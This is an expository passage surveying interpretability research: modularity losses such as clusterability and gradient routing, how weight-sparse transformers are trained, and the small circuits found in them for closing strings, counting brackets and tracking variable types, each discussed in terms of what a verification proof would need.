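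Squaring the weights corrected a flaw in an earlier measure. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) used the share of the plain weights, and by that measure its clustered networks scored 0.99. Positive and negative weights can cancel. If half of the cross-cluster weights in the example were 0.5 and the other half −0.5, they would add up to zero and the formula as printed would give a perfect score of 1, although all eight connections remain. Squares cannot cancel, and in the 2025 paper Golechha and colleagues give this as one reason for using them.

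### What the loss achieved

The 2025 experiments cover multi-layer perceptrons on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer for modular addition, and three families of pretrained language models (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma). The transformer solved modular addition completely with all its components fully clusterable. The frequency strengths in its number representations resembled those that other researchers had found in ordinary networks trained on the same task, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm.

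Language models were also easy to cluster by this measure. After two passes over the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m's clusterability rose from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Golechha and colleagues applied the loss only to the matrices that carry values into and out of the MLP layers, so the attention heads could still mix information from all the clusters between MLP layers.

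They tested whether clustering made circuits smaller in the image networks. For each label, they pruned weights as long as the network still recognised that label, then counted the weights left. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25% more weights than the clustered network's, ranging from 33.3% to 90% across the ten labels. This means clustering shrank the average circuit by about 37%. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits had 8.3% to 67.7% more weights, and the clustered network's circuits were about 26% smaller on average.

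These are useful reductions but not dramatic ones, since the CIFAR-10 circuits contained only around 1% of the weights even in the ordinary network.

The effect on capability is less clear. Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance in the image networks, and accuracy above 95% on every CIFAR-10 label. A network with one convolutional layer would not normally do that well on new photographs, so the figure may refer to images from the training set. For GPT-2 they measured how clusterable each MLP matrix could become before performance fell. This shows that some clustering is possible without loss, but not how much performance would fall with more. When they tested Gemma on chemistry questions by disabling clusters, the ordinary model did better than the clustered one. In 2024 they had predicted that the trade-off would worsen with larger models and harder tasks.

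The argument from Golechha and colleagues that is most relevant to verification is theoretical. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and each region corresponds to a combination of active and inactive neurons. A layer of 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. They argue that if a layer is split into modules, the numbers of combinations in each module are added instead of multiplied, which for four modules of 16 neurons gives 4 × 2¹⁶, or 262,144.

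The sum of the modules' pattern counts is the right total for examining each module alone. But any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in the others, so the whole layer can still have (2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁶⁴ combinations. Clustering reduces the work only if the property to be proved also splits into one statement per module.

They make a similar argument about superposition. The number of nearly independent directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so four 16-dimensional spaces have room for far fewer than one 64-dimensional space. On this view, a clustered layer can store fewer features, and there are fewer places to look for them. This does not rule out Nainani's worry that superposition might increase, because the argument only limits how many features a layer can store with little interference. A clustered layer might still store as many features as an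 unclustered one, with more interference.

### Separate wiring, shared work

Soligo and colleagues distinguish structural modularity, where a network's nodes form communities with denser connections inside than between them, from functional modularity, where each part of the network performs its own function. Clusterability measures only structural modularity, because its formula uses the network's weights but no information about tasks.

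Structural modularity doesn't guarantee that a network's modules do different jobs or are easier to understand. For example, two unconnected copies of any network, with their outputs halved and added together, compute exactly what the original does. No weight joins the copies, so the combined network's structural modularity is perfect. But both copies do the same job, and understanding either one requires understanding the entire original network.

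Golechha's papers show how easily researchers can mistake one kind of modularity for the other. In 2024, the team divided a CIFAR-10 network into four clusters and tested each one by setting activations to zero. They turned off the other three clusters to see whether the remaining one was sufficient to recognise a label, and turned off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. Some clusters recognised certain labels almost on their own, and the team concluded that their training method produces specialised clusters.

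But they did not run the same test on an ordinary network until the 2025 paper, when they found that groups of neurons in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network also specialised in particular labels. In the clustered network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but this specialisation could not be attributed to the loss. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, noting that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well".

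They made a similar correction to their language model results. In February 2025 they reported that an ordinary model needed all four clusters to predict correctly on about 30% of examples, compared with about 1% for a clustered model. In the revised version, a cluster usually fails to predict correctly on its own in both kinds of model. With Gemma, they found hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry problem in either the clustered or the ordinary model, though they say clusters might still specialise at a level of detail they did not test.

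Their explanation is that specialisation depends on whether the features a task needs are localised. If so, specialisation comes more from the task and the data than from the penalty. The results from brain-inspired modular training fit this explanation, since modules had separate functions in the grid worlds but not in modular addition.

A cluster's specialisation determines what its contract can guarantee. If one cluster alone detects whether a picture shows a truck, an engineer can write a guarantee about trucks for that cluster. When several clusters contribute to the answer, each needs a guarantee about its partial score, as in modular addition.

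Even for the truck cluster, the test for sufficiency does not establish a contract, because it sets the other clusters to zero. In the working network, those clusters are active and add to the output scores. A proof that the network recognises trucks would also have to bound how much the other three clusters can add to the scores of the wrong labels.

### What still crosses the boundary

A layer with a high clusterability score can also leave a proof with a lot to account for. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs in four equal clusters, so each output neuron has 16 weights from its own cluster and 48 from the others. If the 16 inside weights are all 1 and the 48 outside weights are all the same size, each outside weight must be about 0.11 to give a clusterability of 0.966, the score Pythia reached with four clusters.

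If every input can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, inputs from the neuron's own cluster add up to at most 16, and inputs from outside add up to at most 48 × 0.109, or about 5.2. So clusters that hold almost 97% of the squared weight can still receive about a third as much from outside as from inside. Squaring makes small weights look negligible even when there are many of them.

The score also does not determine the size of the verification problem. If a single outside weight held all of the outside squared weight, it would be about 0.75 and the other 47 would be zero. The clusterability would be the same, but the outside contribution would be at most 0.75, and the contract would need an assumption about one incoming value instead of 48. A proof would be much easier for this network, even though the loss is the same for both networks.

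The clusterability loss alone leaves small weights between clusters, so a verifier has to treat every connection between clusters as a route by which one cluster can affect another. Deleting these weights and then retraining, much as Soligo and colleagues did, would remove the problem if the network can do without them. Weight-sparse transformers avoid this extra step by keeping most weights at exactly zero during training.

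### Deciding in advance what each region learns

If a penalty on the wiring does not determine which cluster does which job, the person training the network can assign the jobs. Cloud and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called gradient routing. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a number for each weight that indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Training uses these numbers to adjust all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. An engineer might let texts about chemistry adjust only one group of neurons and let all other texts adjust only the rest. Golechha and colleagues describe the method as hard-coding which task each expert specialises in, and they mention one of its advertised benefits, that a user can later remove the network's ability to do one task. They contrast it with MONET,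 by Park and colleagues (2024), in which the experts learn during training which kinds of input to take.

Gradient routing gives a region a known purpose, which neither the n-cut nor the clusterability loss can do, and a known purpose is a good starting point for writing a guarantee. But the mask controls only what the weights learn from. When the network runs, the general region can still use anything the chemistry region computes, and the interface between them can be as wide as in any dense model because no penalty pushes the connecting weights towards zero. The assignment also depends on how well the data is labelled. For example, a chemistry lesson inside a novel labelled as general text will train the general region. Adding a clusterability penalty could reduce the connections between the two regions while the mask still determined what each one learned, but a verifier would still need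 a bound on every connection that remained.

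## How a weight-sparse transformer is trained

Weight-sparse training deletes unwanted weights after every training step, whereas brain-inspired modular training and the clusterability loss leave many of them small. Gao and colleagues released the method in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they call it a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be easier to understand.

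### One training step

The objective is the same as for an ordinary language model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. No term in the objective rewards sparsity. It comes from the last part of each step:

1. Run a batch of text through the model and compute the cross-entropy.
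2. Compute the gradient for every weight, including weights that are currently zero. If the root mean square of the gradients exceeds 1, scale them all down until it equals 1.
3. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
4. In each weight matrix, keep the k weights with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.

The fourth step also applies to the token embeddings (the starting list of numbers for each token) and to the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

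AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, known as its moments: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It moves the weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, and it also shrinks the weight slightly. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.1, whereas the usual value is a tiny number that only prevents division by zero. With a tiny ε, a weight with a faint but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a strong gradient. With ε at 0.1 it moves much less, which should make it harder for noise to push a zero weight past one that is in use.

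Suppose a matrix has five weights and k is 2. The first two weights are 0.50 and −0.30, and the other three are zero. AdamW changes the first two to 0.52 and −0.26 and the others to 0.28, 0.05 and −0.01. The two largest in magnitude are now 0.52 and 0.28, so the other three are set to zero. The network loses the connection whose weight was −0.26 and gains the one whose weight is 0.28. The weight that reached 0.05 starts from zero again on the next step.

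A zero weight can therefore return only if a single update carries it past the smallest surviving weight. This is easier because Gao and colleagues never delete a weight's moments. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, m builds up over many steps even though the weight returns to zero after each one. In their early experiments, keeping moments only for the most important weights made training noticeably worse at every practical setting.

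### From dense to sparse

Training starts with a dense model. Gao and colleagues lower L0, the number of nonzero weights, linearly over the first half of training, though for their largest and sparsest models they found that lowering it over the first 80% worked better. L0 then stays fixed, but which connections are nonzero can still change.

A linear schedule makes the last part of the reduction very steep. If the target is 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and about 10% are at the 45% mark. That share must then fall from 10% to 0.1% by the halfway point. An exponential schedule would spend equal time on each tenfold reduction. The replication in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* switched to an exponential schedule and got a slightly lower loss. It used two-layer models and 2 billion tokens from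 the SimpleStories dataset.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need larger learning rates, so they multiply an ordinary schedule, which rises briefly and then decays, by 1/√L0. This factor reaches about 1.4 times its starting value when L0 has halved, and about 32 times when L0 has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value. The combined rate, which they call a sharkfin schedule, climbs to a sharp peak as L0 reaches its target and then falls. The larger rate plausibly helps because a zero weight has to pass the threshold in one jump, and larger updates make such jumps possible. Without the extra factor, lowering L0 gradually gave no benefit.

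Training also relied on two other stabilisers. Clipping the gradients, as in step 2, was essential. Warming up the learning rate from zero over the first 1% of training was critical at high learning rates and substantially improved the best achievable loss. A longer warm-up was slightly better.

Because of a bug, the embeddings, the output matrix and the constants went from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse at both prediction and interpretability, so Gao and colleagues left it in. They also tried schedules that reduce L0 rapidly in the first few steps and reached a similar final loss, so it is unclear how gradual the reduction needs to be in a well-tuned run.

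### Two weights per neuron

An MLP layer in a model with 2,048 residual channels typically has 8,192 neurons, so its input matrix has 2,048 × 8,192 = 16,777,216 weights. If only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, that leaves about 16,800, or roughly two per neuron, compared with 2,048 per neuron in a dense model.

Keeping the largest weights in the matrix does not spread them evenly across neurons. If the remaining weights were placed at random, about 13% of the neurons, more than 1,000, would have no incoming weights. A neuron that has also lost its outgoing weights and its constant is dead. It wastes space in the model, and gradient updates cannot revive it. The gradient on an incoming weight is multiplied by the outgoing weights, which are zero, and the gradient on an outgoing weight is multiplied by the neuron's activation, which is also zero.

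To reduce the number of dead neurons, Gao and colleagues do not zero a weight if doing so would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. In the matrix above, keeping four weights for each of 8,192 neurons would require 32,768 nonzero weights, about twice the 1-in-1,000 budget, so at least 1 weight in 512 would stay nonzero.

The floor is the part of the training recipe they doubt most. It raises the loss, its effect on interpretability is unclear, and they are not sure they would use it again. They suspect it keeps alive some irrelevant neurons that would otherwise have died, which could make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret than it should. Many neurons die during training even with the floor.

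### Why not a smooth penalty

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights (L0), because shrinking a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves L0 unchanged. The count drops only when a weight reaches exactly zero. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) solved this by multiplying each weight by a random gate that is sometimes exactly zero. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open. If three gates are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected L0 is 1.5. The expected L0 changes smoothly with these probabilities, so gradient descent can reduce it when it is added to the loss as a penalty.

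Gao and colleagues compared this method with top-k, their rule of keeping the k largest weights, on a toy language task. Under a strong penalty, the gated models often closed all their gates and stopped learning. To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum value for the penalty and changed how they initialized the gates. Even then, the gated models had a slightly higher loss than the top-k models at every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues note that Gale and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in machine translation.

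A small gap on a toy task is modest evidence, but top-k has another advantage. It lets the researcher choose L0 directly, whereas with a penalty the researcher chooses how strongly to penalize open gates and finds out afterwards how many weights the model kept. Gao and colleagues could therefore widen a model while holding L0 constant, which separated the effect of model size from the effect of the number of connections. Doubling the width quadruples the number of possible positions for a weight, so the same number of nonzero weights can be arranged in far more ways.

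Zhu and Gupta (2017) had already trained sparse models by starting with dense ones and pruning them gradually. Evci and colleagues (2021) used a method similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a slightly different rule for choosing which weights to drop. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) also ran the model on its top-k weights, but they stored the values of the other weights in main memory instead of zeroing them, so an excluded weight can grow over many steps until it enters the top k.

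### Changes to the transformer

The model is a GPT-2-style transformer. Most of the changes to it are meant to keep zeros meaningful or to stop the model from using its few nonzero weights on trivial tasks.

GPT-2 rescales the residual stream with LayerNorm before each layer reads it. LayerNorm first subtracts the average over the channels, which can make empty channels nonzero and active ones zero. If four channels hold 3, 0, 0 and 1, subtracting their average of 1 gives 2, −1, −1 and 0. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which gives about 1.9, 0, 0 and 0.6, so zeros stay zero. Its learned scaling factors can also be merged into the weights that read the channels without adding any nonzero weights. Liu and colleagues removed normalisation altogether, which is a more drastic remedy than RMSNorm.

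The model also uses a rule called AbsTopK to make activations sparse, as step 4 does for weights. At each node location, it keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and zeroes the rest. An MLP layer that reads 2,048 channels therefore receives at most 512 nonzero values. The rule also applies to the queries, keys and values, to the neurons, and to each layer's output. It does not apply to the residual stream itself, which is the sum of many outputs and rarely contains exact zeros.

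Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights concentrate the residual stream's activity in fewer channels even without AbsTopK. In the replication on SimpleStories, applying the 25% rule to the residual stream as well slightly lowered the loss.

Each attention head has only 16 channels. If the heads together are as wide as the model, as in GPT-2, each layer has 128 heads. Gao and colleagues report that smaller heads seem more likely to do one recognisable job, but call the evidence anecdotal. Small heads also run less efficiently. Some models also have an attention sink, a learned number for each head that they add to the total when converting match scores into proportions. A large sink lets a head move almost no information when no earlier token is relevant. The sinks made attention circuits cleaner with little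 increase in loss.

One component, a bigram table, stays dense. It holds a score for every pair of tokens, and the model adds the row for the latest token to its final scores. If "import" often follows "from" in the data, the table can store that fact so the sparse weights don't have to. The table improved the loss and its meaning is easy to state, but it is large. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. By the same arithmetic as before, all the other matrices in a model with eight layers and 2,048 channels would have about 0.4 million nonzero weights at 1 in 1,000, or about 0.8 million with the floor of four. Most of the nonzero numbers in such a model would be in the table. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would need a table of some 2.5 billion entries, so this method depends on a small vocabulary.

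Most of the models have no positional embeddings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Leaving them out made little difference to the loss. A transformer can still infer position because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a share of 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/100 at the hundredth. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues supplied positions through extra channels that the model could read but not write to, which gave sparser attention patterns and better interpretability. Most of their experiments therefore do not use the most interpretable version they tried.

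### Sizes and data

Most experiments use eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and passages of up to 256 tokens. The sparsest models have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. A model of the standard size has roughly 411 million weights, counting the zeros, if it follows GPT-2's layout. This is consistent with the 0.4 billion listed on the page for one of the released models, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, but OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* lists the same model at 475 million.

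The training data is Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. It consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to the full range of Python. Inspired by TinyStories, a dataset of very simple stories for training small language models, Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would make interesting circuits appear in small models. They did not test whether it did. Dense and sparse models trained on the same code can still be compared fairly, but any one circuit may be tidy partly because the code is. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so they saw little reason to train for longer.

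### What the ablation experiments tested

Gao and colleagues tested most of these choices by changing one at a time and retraining across a range of learning rates. They used models 256, 512 and 1,024 channels wide, smaller than the standard 2,048, and measured prediction loss. The results are good evidence that clipping, warm-up, the learning-rate factor and the bigram table help a sparse model predict Python, but weaker evidence about interpretability. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability separately for activation sparsity, and for the other choices they often judged it by inspecting the models.

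The recipe also changed during the project. Gao and colleagues warn that many experiments used slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare. Their best-known circuit, which closes a quotation with the matching quotation mark, comes from a model that departs from the standard recipe. OpenAI describes this model as an older one with 118 million weights, trained for several values of L0 at once. It also has more than the standard eight layers, since the circuit uses an attention head in layer 10.

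## The circuits found in weight-sparse transformers

Even the sparsest of these models has hundreds of thousands of nonzero weights, far too many to read one by one. So Gao and colleagues picked simple tasks that the models can do and searched for the few nodes that each task needs.

### How circuit pruning works

The researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the model reads the beginning of a piece of Python code and chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether to open a file for reading or writing, with only the file's name as a clue. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers.

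Circuit pruning gives every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text (mean ablation). The setting is the same at every token of every example, so a node is either in the circuit for the whole task or out of it.

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value from the other example in the pair. This made good scores easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits. Suppose the task is to remember whether a variable called "total" holds a Python string or a Python set. Both examples use the name "total", so a node that copies the name has the same activation in both, and swapping them changes nothing. The search would leave that node out, although the model needs it to find the right variable. Freezing the node at its average instead erases the name, which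 raises the task loss.

Each switch depends on a number τ between −1 and 1, and the node is on when τ is above zero. Training adjusts these numbers, leaves the model's weights alone, and minimises

ℓ = ℓ_task + c × k

where ℓ_task is the cross-entropy on the task, k is the number of nodes that are on, and c is the price of a node. If c is 0.0001, the value from which Gao and colleagues started their search for good settings, switching a node off pays only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

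Gradient descent cannot train a switch directly, just as it cannot directly minimise L0. The algorithm runs the model with the true on-off setting but computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it indicates whether τ should go up or down.

After training, the algorithm finds the number of nodes that brings the task loss to exactly a target value, normally 0.15. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have that loss, compared with 0.69 for one that split its probability evenly between the two answers. The algorithm also rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

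The results depend heavily on settings such as c and the learning rate, so they tuned these separately for each combination of model and task. Each combination took 256 pruning runs, or 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks. The circuits were generally poor in the first runs and much better by the last. The final circuit is the smallest that this search found, and a smaller one may exist. Still, at every target loss, the method found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that keeps the nodes a gradient estimate ranks as most important.

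### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges. They compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss on Python code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

Some of that gap comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If pruning a dense model leaves 50 residual channels feeding 20 neurons, the circuit has 1,000 edges between them, because every channel connects to every neuron. In a sparse model, a circuit with 70 nodes might have only a few dozen edges. Counting edges makes sense for a proof, because the proof must bound each edge's contribution. But a 16-fold difference in edges does not mean that the sparse model uses a sixteenth as many neurons.

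The replication in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* counted nodes instead, in models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun of the right gender, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model. On a third task, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. So the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits seems to hold beyond Python, though not for every task or model.

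Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task, because the model can still do the task when everything else is frozen. To test whether the circuits were also necessary, Gao and colleagues then froze their nodes and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the tasks collapsed, which makes it unlikely that pruning had discarded a complete second route to the answer, since that route would have kept working. This does not establish that the nodes do the same thing in the full model as in the pruned one, and the replication gives evidence that sometimes they do not.

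A circuit one-sixteenth the size of a dense one can still be a lot to read. In Gao and colleagues' plots, the average circuit has between several hundred and a few thousand edges across models of different sizes. They analyzed only three circuits by hand, in two models, and chose those circuits because they looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes that barely affected the task and running experiments to check the description of each node.

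### Closing a string

Python accepts both "hello" and 'hello', but the closing mark has to match the opening one. In this task the string sits inside a function call, so the opening and closing tokens each combine a bracket with a quotation mark. The model has to carry the type of mark across the whole string.

The circuit does this in two stages. At the opening token, the embedding puts a signal in one residual channel for a single mark and in another for a double mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to the single mark and another to the double mark. Call their activations s and d. Both neurons write to the same two channels, with roughly this effect:

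- Channel 985 receives something like d + s, which is positive after either mark. It signals that a string has opened here.
- Channel 460 receives something like d − s, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. It signals the type.

An attention head in layer 10 then retrieves the type. It uses channel 460 as its value and channel 985 as its key, so the opening token gets a high match score and the ordinary tokens inside the string do not. At the position where the string should end, the head attends almost entirely to the opening token and copies the type from there to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

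The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two edges lead into the neurons and four lead out of them, one feeds the key, one feeds the value, and the last carries the head's result to channel 83. The head's query needs no edge because Gao and colleagues treat it as a constant. When they tested this by fixing the query at one value across the entire training distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. So the constant accounts for over four-fifths of the query's contribution, and the small remainder varies with the text.

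Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in the task. They also checked whether the nodes keep their meaning outside the task. Channel 83 does so consistently across all kinds of Python code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They picked that example for its clarity, and other nodes in the circuit are less clear.

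The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the network in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 stay active when the full model runs, so a contract for these four components would have to cover them too. Even so, 41 is very few compared with a dense transformer with 2,048 residual channels, where a single MLP neuron has 4,096 edges. Gao and colleagues think someone could find this circuit by following edges, without starting from a task.

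### Counting brackets

Python writes a list in square brackets, as in `[5, 3, 11]`, and a list can contain other lists, as in `[[5, 3], [11, 3]]`. In this task the model has to end a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`, which is a single token. The circuit comes from a different model, which OpenAI has released.

A programmer would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The model computes an average instead:

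1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. A value channel of a head in layer 2 adds up those three signals, which makes it an open-bracket detector.
3. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token so far gets an equal share of its attention. It therefore outputs the average of the detector over all the tokens and writes it to channel 1249.
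4. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. Only when the query is large enough does this head write to channel 1079, which makes the model predict two closing brackets.

As a simplified example, a ten-token list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 if it has one opening bracket and 2/10 = 0.2 if it has two. A threshold of 0.15 would separate the two cases.

The head in layer 4 gets its threshold from its attention sink. Attention is divided in proportion to e raised to each score, so a token with a match score of 2 counts as about 7, while a sink with a score of 10 counts as about 22,000. If 20 tokens each score 2, together they get less than 1% of the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If they each score 12, they get more than 99%. A modest change in the query can therefore switch the head from nearly off to nearly fully on.

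Channel 1249 needs more than two values because the size of its activation distinguishes text outside any list, text in a flat list, and text in a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every node in their circuits with a version that can take only two values. The circuits could often still do the task, but some nodes could not be replaced this way. Explanations of those nodes have to cover how strongly they are active as well as when.

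The researchers simplified the circuit partly by hand to reach 7 nodes and 4 edges. A head in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, roughly amplifying what the layer 2 head wrote, and the last MLP layer processes channel 1079 further. They removed both and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate. To check that these parts were redundant, they replaced each one in the full model with a linear function of its input. Each replacement raised the loss about four-fifths less than setting the part's contribution to zero did. The increase per token was 0.0007 rather than 0.004 for layer 3, and 0.000058 rather than 0.000269 for the last MLP layer.

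Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling is powerful enough to hide superposition, but they think it only removed harmless duplication here. The simplified description leaves out the computation that accounts for the missing fifth.

The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The parts the researchers omitted, 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, have another 1,217. The total is 1,500 edges, compared with four in the simplified diagram. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" of the mechanism but doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

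### Two failures that the circuit predicted

If the model really averages a bracket signal, it should make particular mistakes, and the researchers used the circuit to work out which ones.

The average covers all the text so far, including text outside the list, so an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. When the researchers put the line "# Don't get distracted: [" above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

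The average also shrinks as the text gets longer. In the simplified numbers, a nested list averages 0.2 after ten tokens but only 2/20 = 0.1 after twenty, the same as a flat list after ten. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested lists of up to about 70 elements on the full, unpruned model. As the lists grew, the value in channel 1249 and the probability of the right ending fell together, and on the longer lists the model chose the wrong ending.

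The long lists are the more informative test because lengthening a list changes an average but not an exact count of opening brackets. The bracket in the comment would also mislead a model that kept an exact count, unless it could tell comments from code. Small models often do worse on long inputs, so the failure on long lists could have some other cause, but the close match with channel 1249 supports the explanation from the circuit.

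Both predictions concern inputs outside the set that Gao and colleagues used for pruning, and the predicted failures appeared in the unpruned model. This is better evidence that they understood the mechanism than a low task loss in a pruned copy. The circuit can also be used to work out what a guarantee must include. "The model closes nested lists correctly" is false, but the circuit shows that a true version would need a limit on length and a condition on the text before the list.

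The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it isn't a quirk of weight-sparse models. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are largely the same ones that dense models predict poorly. Dense models may well average brackets in the same way, but the shared failure doesn't prove that they do, and nobody has traced the corresponding computation in them.

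### Tracking the type of a variable

Suppose a program initializes the variable "current" as either "set()" or an empty string, then mentions it again some lines later. The likely next token is ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string, so the model has to look up how the variable was initialized.

The model cannot copy the type from the earlier "current" to the later one, because the earlier "current" comes before "set()" and a token's position contains no information about later tokens.

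The model solves this in two steps, each using one attention head. When it reaches "set()", a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name "current" into that position, which then holds both the name and the type. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The key at the "set()" position now matches, so the head copies the type from there to the final position, and the model predicts ".add".

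Gao and colleagues say they "believe" this is the algorithm and describe it as a partial explanation. It uses four query-key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. They also pruned and studied the version of the task in which the variable is always called "current". A circuit for that version only needs to handle one name, so it does not show how the model keeps several variables apart.

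Larger models must constantly attach facts to names and retrieve them later, and this mechanism is the closest of the three to that task. It is also the one the researchers describe most cautiously.

### One weight at a time

Circuit pruning starts with a task, so it can explain only what a model does on the tasks researchers think to test. A weight in the string circuit might also do something unrelated in code without strings. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead start from single weights and try to describe when each one matters across the full range of the model's training text.

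They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text and record how much the prediction changes at each position. They then give a large language model (LLM), Gemini 3 Flash, the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side of each. The LLM writes a short Python function to predict when the weight matters, which returns true or false for each position. They ask for 100 functions per weight and keep the one with the best score.

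The score depends on four measurements of the model's cross-entropy:

- L₀ is the loss of the unchanged model.
- L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere.
- L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule is true.
- L_not is the loss with the weight present only where the rule is false.

From these they calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

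score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that comes back when the weight is present only where the rule is true. Inverse is the share that comes back when the weight is present only where the rule is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. If the loss is 2.34004 with the weight present only where the rule is true, recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.0004 = 0.9. If the loss is 2.34036 with the weight present only where the rule is false, inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9.

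A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. A random rule that is true half of the time would score about 0.5. A rule that is always true would score a perfect 1 while explaining nothing, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that is true at more than half of the positions.

One weight in an MLP layer of Gao and colleagues' model has the rule "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", the Python keywords for loading other code. Its recovery is 100% and its inverse is 0%.

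An LLM that writes 100 rules for the same text may produce one that fits by chance. The researchers therefore rescored each chosen rule on fresh text, first on one new sample and then on ten more. The robust rate counts a weight only if its rule's average score over those ten samples is above 0.75 and clearly distinguishable from the average for a weight with no real pattern. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. Two are weight-sparse: one of Gao and colleagues' Python models and a model from the replication on simple stories. The other two are dense: Pythia-70m and the replication's dense model, which has the same architecture as its sparse one.

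| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test became stricter. The sparse model of simple stories had 1.6 times the rate of its dense counterpart on the text used to write the rules, and more than six times the rate on the robust measure. This pair gives the cleanest comparison because the models share an architecture and training data. The same order held for every threshold and for all four LLMs that the researchers tried as rule-writers. An earlier abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column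 rather than the robust rate.

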